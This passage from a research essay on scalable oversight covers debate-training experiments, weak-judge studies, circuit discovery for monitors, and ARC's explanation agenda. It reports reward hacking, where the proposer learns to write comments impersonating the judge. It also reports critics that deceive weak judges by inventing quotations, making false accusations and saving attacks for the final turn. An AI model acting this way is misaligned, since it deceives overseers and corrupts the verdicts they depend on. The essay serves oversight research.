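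Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of her responses did this by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, her accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed close to it.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
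|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, though that is only about 2 percentage points. The lasting accuracy is more useful in practice, because someone without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so needs a method that doesn't get worse when they train for too long.

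Kenton and colleagues also measured whether the judge's verdicts remained reliable, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a judge that accepted every answer would score 75% if 75% of the answers were correct. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob but kept its value for much longer with him.

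To check stability, the researchers had Alice play slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. If the two were cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, each new Alice would keep beating the slightly earlier Bob. Alice did improve in this way for about the first 40% of training, and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, neither made consistent progress, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. This is the best evidence so far that two language-model debaters can settle, at least for the length of one training run.

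The stable training was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. Some of the delay in reward hacking could come from this slower training, and a baseline trained equally slowly would show how much. But slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak, or why accuracy stayed level after both players had stopped improving.

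The critic also had to keep learning. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Showing the judge two of Alice's solutions side by side did not help either. Alice learned to exploit those comparisons even faster than single verdicts, although reading two cases together had provided most of the benefit in the experiments with hidden stories.

### When the critic fools the judge

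Bob can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long answers. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, debate training will by default produce debaters that hack the judge.

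A concurrent experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge in one set of runs. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained with an answer key. But after about 50 training steps with the longer form of debate, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

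The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In longer debates, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the same habits appeared more gradually.

Answers improved even as verdicts got worse. This was possible because training compared several attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between their rewards mattered. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still gets four times as much reward on average, and the proposer can learn from that difference even though the judge's verdicts are unreliable.

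The two projects differed in several ways. Kenton and colleagues stress that the Qwen model had little left to learn on its easier problems, and that its trainers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), probably to make room for improvement. Their own model still had to learn both the problems and the critiques. They also used more capable models and updated all of the policy's weights.

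Their other runs suggest that the word limit and the strength of the judge are likely causes. Removing the word limit let Bob dominate. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Bob, the critic, speak last can't be the whole explanation, because he also spoke last in the main experiment, where the judge's verdicts remained reliable.

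Letting Alice answer Bob's critique made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The verdicts improved even though her replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Letting her reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

Instructions mattered much less than rewards. Bob's usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because he lost points for agreeing with Alice. Similarly, when Alice was told to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. A reward can therefore override an opposing instruction, whether it is a bad instruction to the proposer or a good one to the critic.

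### A protocol that failed to learn

In prover-estimator debate, one side supplies subclaims and the other estimates their probabilities. It has stronger proofs behind it than any of these games, but the first attempt to train it went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions. A larger model replaced the human who judges the last claim.

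Neither role learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In one transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 0.5.

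Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that there is a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient training can learn. The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would reach an equilibrium. They also trained the estimator to match the larger model's verdicts, not to minimise the prover's reward, so the game differed from the one in the proofs. Although they say the failure wasn't merely a matter of scale, they list small models and shallow debates among its likely causes. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 training rounds. The experiment does show that a guarantee about equilibrium is no use if the models can't produce coherent subclaims.

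### Whether verdicts get closer to the truth

Other experiments leave the debaters untrained and test only whether a critic helps a weaker judge recognise wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposes an answer, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. The judge sees the whole problem, so it can check their claims. In the comparison, the proposer defends its answer with no critic.

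Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
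| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise what it was told. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the first pair to 7.3 points. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of capability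 for the judge.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts, just as refutation had added little in the hidden-story debates. A single critique can therefore help an untrained system with little computation.

However, it may not last through training. The critic in these experiments was free to agree, so its agreement was informative, and judges in the three successful pairs ended up about as accurate as the critic. Bob was also willing to agree at first, but his reward trained him to stop agreeing. Once a critic objects to everything, the judge has to check the objections to work out which are good.

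Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people with AI judges on little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half of the 507 human participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

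The gain from debate is significant, but the final accuracy is only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had only made people doubt their first answers and guess. The consultancy group started near 50%, so it could not have gained in this way. When groups voted after the debate, with more weight given to confident members, accuracy was higher, at 65.3%.

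Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. When the judges had no planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. When the researchers planted true or false beliefs through instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since debate helped some AI judges.

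Claims about these subjects are harder to check than claims in the code and logic tasks. A judge can test a claim about a program by working through an example, but it can't verify a claim about the history of supersonic aircraft from the transcript. Carro and colleagues did not train any debaters, so their results don't show what arguments the judges would face from debaters that had practised on them.

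### Whether the decisive evidence was shown

For finding important components, the information that emerges during a debate matters more than who wins. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which used human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. As in the later training experiment, the judge could read only short quotations from the story. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 as the debater, accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy.

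The researchers then went through every wrong verdict in the human sessions and recorded what had gone wrong. One verdict could have several causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | Does not apply |
| Honest side left out important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest side | 20% | 38% |
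| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| The two sides did not respond to each other | Does not apply | 21% |

Adding an opponent removes the biggest problem with consultancy, because a dishonest speaker can no longer single-handedly keep the key passage out of the discussion. But in nearly half of the debates that ended in the wrong answer, the honest debater failed to present important evidence, despite having access to the whole story and a reason to win. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make this mistake less often. In some other debates, the evidence was presented but the judge missed it.

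These percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts of each kind. The researchers did not analyze correct verdicts in the same way, so they can't say how often debates bring out the decisive passage overall. A judge may reach the right answer from weaker evidence, or because the dishonest debater argued badly.

The amount of text a debater quotes is a poor measure of how well it chooses quotes. Human consultants showed the judge more new text per round than human debaters did (402 characters compared with 362), but judges did worse with the consultants. The 96% increase in quoted words after debate training therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to quote the passages that mattered.

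The mathematics experiments leave a similar gap, because Kenton and colleagues did not count how often Bob identified the error that made Alice's answer wrong. They report that some of his critiques pointed to steps she had skipped, while others quibbled over wording, such as whether a number had to be real. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so Bob could win with a poor objection to a wrong solution.

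In a separate test, Bob was rewarded for accuracy against the answer key instead of for opposition, and learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When the reward was for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, Bob improved only slowly. A policy may therefore be able to detect a wrong answer without being able to show a weaker judge why it is wrong.

Researchers could measure this directly by marking the decisive passage, faulty step or important component before training, then counting how often the players reveal it, including in games the judge decides correctly.

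## Finding the same components without an opponent

In the three-component network, the minimiser was useful only because listing C gave the maximiser an incentive to list B. A single search with a different target, or a different test for what to keep, can also find B and sometimes C. This removes the need for a second policy and avoids the risk that two policies cycle without converging.

### Searching only for helpful components

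One proposal takes the harmful components out of the target instead of adding them to the list. It has two steps.

1. Find the set of components with the highest score, with no limit on its size. If contributions add up, this set includes every helpful component and no harmful one.
2. Find the smallest set that reaches most of that score, say 95%.

If A and B are each worth 4 and C is worth −4, the first step gives a score of 8. A alone gives only half of that, so the second step must list both A and B.

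The argument for this shortcut starts from what adversarial selection should deliver. Let P be the total of all positive contributions and N the total of all negative ones, so that the network scores P + N. Suppose the game ends with a list that accounts for a share 1 − τ of that score, and that the list's own positive and negative contributions add up to p and n. Then

p + n = (1 − τ)(P + N),

which rearranges to

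p = (1 − τ)P + (N − n) − τN.

If the minimiser has listed nearly all the negative contributions and τ is small, then N − n and τN are both close to zero. In that case p ≈ (1 − τ)P, so the positive part of the game's list accounts for a share of about 1 − τ of all the positive contributions. Someone who needs only that part can search for it directly.

The term τN is small compared with P, but it may not be small compared with the network's score. If P = 100, N = −96 and τ = 0.05, the network scores 4. A game that lists every negative component needs positive ones totaling 99.8. The direct search can stop at 95, so it may leave out positive contributions totaling 5, which is more than the network's score. The more a network's components cancel, the smaller τ has to be.

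On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, a search that only had to match the whole model could stop at a logit difference of 3.56. Removing the two negative heads from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07, so the new target would require the search to reach 3.87, which is 95% of 4.07.

If contributions add up, the method also needs far fewer evaluations than a greedy game. Measuring each of the model's 156 heads and neuron layers once takes 156 evaluations, while a greedy game that lists 26 of them takes about 3,700. When components interact, the first step needs a proper search, but that search still has a single objective that no opponent keeps changing.

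A monitor that uses the shorter list has to compare the list's score with that of the network with only the harmful components ablated. On the earlier input where D takes over from B, the list of A and B scores 4 and so does the whole network, so comparing those two would raise no alarm. With C ablated, however, the network scores 8, and the gap shows a contribution from outside the list. The monitor must leave all other components running. If it kept only the components that had helped on trusted inputs, it would also ablate D, and the gap would disappear.

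The method fails when a component's sign depends on what else is present. Suppose a network has two components, X and Y, and

score = 3x + 3y − 4xy,

where x and y are 1 for a component that is included and 0 for one that is ablated. Each component alone scores 3, but together they score 2. The first step picks either X or Y, sets the target at 3, and the second step returns the same single component. Measuring the two separately is no better, because both look helpful and their predicted total is 6. In the adversarial game, the maximiser lists X for a score of 3, the minimiser replies with Y, and the estimate ends at the correct value of 2 with both components on the list.

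In real networks, whether a component helps or hurts can depend on which other components are active. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small normally lowers the score on the indirect-object task, but it began to help when Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads. Dividing the heads into helpful and harmful ones is therefore only an approximation.

### Keeping whatever changes the output

Many circuit-discovery methods pick up negative components because they select connections that change the output in either direction. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts with the whole network and works back from the output. It cuts one connection at a time, measures how much the output changes, and restores the connection if the change exceeds a threshold. Attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to approximate the effect of every cut at once.

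In the three-component network, each cut changes the score by 4, so any threshold below 4 keeps A, B and C. The game produces the same list but needs many more evaluations. In GPT-2 small, one pass over the roughly 32,000 connections takes about 32,000 evaluations, while a greedy game of 500 turns takes about 16 million.

Both approaches have trouble with the two negative heads in the indirect-object circuit, because each head hides the other's effect. The table applies a threshold of 0.2 to the logit differences Wang and colleagues measured.

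| Search | Effects measured | Heads kept |
|---|---|---|
| Score each head separately in the full circuit | 10.7: 0.17; 11.10: 0.03 | Neither |
| Cut 11.10 first, then test 10.7 | 0.03, then 0.94 | 10.7 |
| Cut 10.7 first, then test 11.10 | 0.17, then 0.80 | 11.10 |
| Game: the minimiser adds heads to the other 24 | 10.7: 0.94, then 11.10: 0.03 | 10.7 |

Cutting in sequence keeps only one of the two heads, and the order determines which. The game does no better, because once the minimiser has listed 10.7, adding 11.10 changes the estimate too little to count.

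The game has an advantage over a search that cuts components one at a time when a helpful component works by blocking a harmful one. Suppose A adds 4, and S subtracts 4 unless a third component, H, is active. The whole network scores 4. The search may cut S first, and the score doesn't change because H is already blocking S. With S gone, cutting H changes nothing either, so only A is left. In the game, the maximiser lists A, the minimiser lists S and brings the estimate to 0, and the maximiser lists H to restore it to 4. A monitor would need both S and H on the list to detect an input on which H stopped working.

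Other methods choose all the connections together. Edge pruning gives each connection a strength between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the strengths by gradient descent, with a penalty for each connection it keeps. Because this kind of search accounts for interactions between connections, it can find smaller circuits that perform about as well as those found by testing connections one at a time.

But the search can also more easily leave out components that cancel each other. In the three-component network, it can turn B and C down together, keeping the score at 4 throughout and avoiding the penalty on two connections. If the search is rewarded for high performance instead of for matching the network, it keeps B, but the incentive to drop C is even stronger. Some circuits found by edge pruning score higher on their task than the full model, as one would expect if the search had discarded negative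 components.

Joint optimisation therefore suits the positive-only method, which is meant to exclude harmful components and needs a search that can handle interactions. The slower one-at-a-time search is better for a researcher who wants the harmful components on the list, even though it is the weaker optimiser.

### Counting surprise in bits

All of these searches need a rule for when to stop adding detail. ARC has suggested surprise accounting, which chooses the explanation with the smallest total of

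surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is given.

An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a certain outcome carries none.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but always outputs True. Each half of the circuit has seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. If both halves take the same eight independent inputs, there are 256 possible combinations of input values. Someone who knows nothing about the circuit gives True a 50% chance on each combination, so their total surprise at the outputs is 256 bits.

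| What the explanation points out | Bits to explain | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91 | 107 |
| Also, that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The first fact takes 1 bit to state because the gate could have been AND or OR. It raises the chance of True to 75%, which leaves about 0.42 bits for each input. The second fact covers 15 places where whether one half has a NOT gate determines whether the other does, and it takes 1 bit for each place. It makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree (a correlation of −0.125), so the chance of True rises to 78%. This saves about 15 bits, almost exactly the number needed to state the fact.

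The third fact covers seven pairs of gates, again at 1 bit per pair. Together with the second, it implies that the lower half always computes the opposite of the upper half. So one of the two is always True, and the OR gate always outputs True.

An explanation's total improves when its parts work well together, but the total does not provide a way to find those parts. A search that considered one correspondence at a time would stop at 107 bits, because each correspondence adds one bit and saves less than that on its own. A greedy player in the adversarial game also has trouble finding components that matter only in combination.

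Surprise accounting discourages a search from cherry-picking. Suppose the earlier sum of 10,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01, has a true total of 0. Revealing 100 positive terms takes at least 100 bits, one for each sign, and moves the estimate from 0 to 1, which adds about 0.7 bits of surprise at the true total. Even if the true total were 1, revealing those terms would reduce the surprise by only about 0.7 bits, so the search would leave them out in either case.

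Surprise accounting doesn't recover B and C, though. If including a component takes 1 bit, A alone matches the network's score with 1 bit, while A, B and C together need 3. The explanation with the fewest bits still leaves out the cancelling pair. Surprise accounting would need the positive-only target, or an opponent, to justify including them.

There is also no agreed way to count the bits. An explanation could be measured by its length, the information it supplies about the network's internal values, or the computation needed to use it. In the boolean circuit, the first two give the same count. But someone could cheat by building the answer into the estimator and offering a one-bit explanation that switches it on. Counting computation would expose this if the estimator had to run the circuit on all 256 inputs to get the answer, and it would also allow comparisons between different estimators.

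Calculating the remaining surprise requires knowing the true outcome or being able to sample it. A search can do this on its training inputs, but an estimator that receives arguments about an unknown quantity can't, so surprise accounting can't protect it from cherry-picked arguments. Limiting the total bits would reduce the damage, since 100 bits can reveal at most 100 signs and shift the estimate by 1, but it would limit honest arguments just as strictly.

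### One explanation for every question

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, the goal behind ARC's newer plan. Under this principle, a single explanation of a network has to work for questions chosen at random.

Random sampling sets the standard. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The principle holds that for every type of network there is an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, given an explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network. Writing c for the question and x for the random input, the requirement is

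average over c of (estimate − true average over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x.

The random question prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, as it could in a first version that had only one question. When the question comes after the explanation, the explanation has to describe the structure of the network instead.

The estimator must also use the network's structure. Suppose its explanation suggests an average output of 0, and it then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. ARC's estimator should return 100/2ⁿ rather than the sample average of 1, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest. The same default lets a cherry-picker mislead an estimator, but here the estimator itself selects which inputs to check.

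In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a circuit takes 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. It need not include the 49%, because the estimator can calculate that by trying the combinations. If the estimator has time to try only some of them, it treats the rest as equally likely to output 0 or 1, and its estimate improves with more computing power.

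Understanding structure could help most with rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. An estimator that used the conditions' independence could measure each one separately, with about 3 million runs in all.

A second algorithm would track the network's training and build the explanation as the network develops. ARC aims for this to take about as much computing power as the training itself. The estimator would not check whether the explanation was true, because checking could multiply its running time by the number of parameters in the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

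ARC considers it safe to skip the check because the accuracy requirement applies to the whole procedure, including the algorithm that writes the explanation. Under ARC's plan, users of the estimate have to trust the process that wrote the explanation, whereas an opponent is meant to make even an explanation from an untrusted source safe to use. The explanation may also be as large and unreadable as the network, so it would not give a researcher a list of important components.

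### How far ARC has got

The results so far are mostly for networks with random weights, where there is no learned structure and the explanation can be empty. Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, their best method reaches the same accuracy as sampling in less time when the target error is small enough, and that the speedup grows in proportion to the width. In their experiments, the method's advantage over sampling also grew as the event became rarer.

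These methods break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve them. Wu and colleagues conjecture a bound on the squared error proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks. With K = 3, doubling the depth would make the bound eight times as large. ARC promises at least $100,000 in prizes in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, but the contest also uses random networks.

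In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported partial progress on trained networks, in a case with one very wide hidden layer where only the weights after that layer are trained. Tracking the low-order cumulants isn't enough there, because training can make the high-order ones the largest. The explanation instead includes a set of coefficients that describe the trained function, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. ARC had not yet found an efficient way to add up their effects. Even a full solution would cover a network far simpler than GPT-2 small, which researchers can already study with the other methods in this section.

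### Objections and a reply

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025. ARC introduces his posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. He worries most about facts that a network has learned from data and that nothing inside it can explain. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. An explanation has to take that as given. But if the explanation could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it would not help detect deception.

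Matolcsi also doubted that a search could use its computing power on the right things. A model may contain the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects them. A search rewarded for good explanations might derive Newton's theory of gravity and run out of computing power before it reached anything dangerous. He called this the problem of capacity allocation, and ARC had no solution when he left.

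The 2026 comment that described ARC's new plan was a reply to Matolcsi, almost certainly from Paul Christiano. The commenter mentions being back at ARC, and *returning to arc* (2026) announces the return of ARC's executive director. Christiano holds that post, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

According to the reply, ARC no longer needs to decide which parts of a computation deserve an explanation, because it now aims to explain all of them. For example, if a chess model wins much less often after losing its queen, an estimator should be able to predict the size of the drop from the model's mechanism more accurately than by playing out games. The explanation leaves unstructured details to the estimator.

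The method would take only facts about the training data as given, and would prefer simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up very few of a model's parameters. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for an explanation of this claim instead of assuming it.

This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, but the difficulty reappears elsewhere. The writer accepts that explaining everything makes the plan look much more ambitious. The problem of allocating capacity also returns when ARC has to choose which facts about the data to learn. The proposed answer is to learn whatever is needed to predict the network's training loss, on the grounds that this should cover anything the network itself could have learned. ARC has not made that part its main focus.

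Matolcsi also raised a practical problem. Companies may keep adapting a model whose main training finished years ago, without anyone building an explanation alongside it. He thought ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. Adversarial selection and the circuit-discovery methods avoid this problem because they can start from any finished network.

He put the chance that the full plan works at about 0%. In *returning to arc*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks finding one is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
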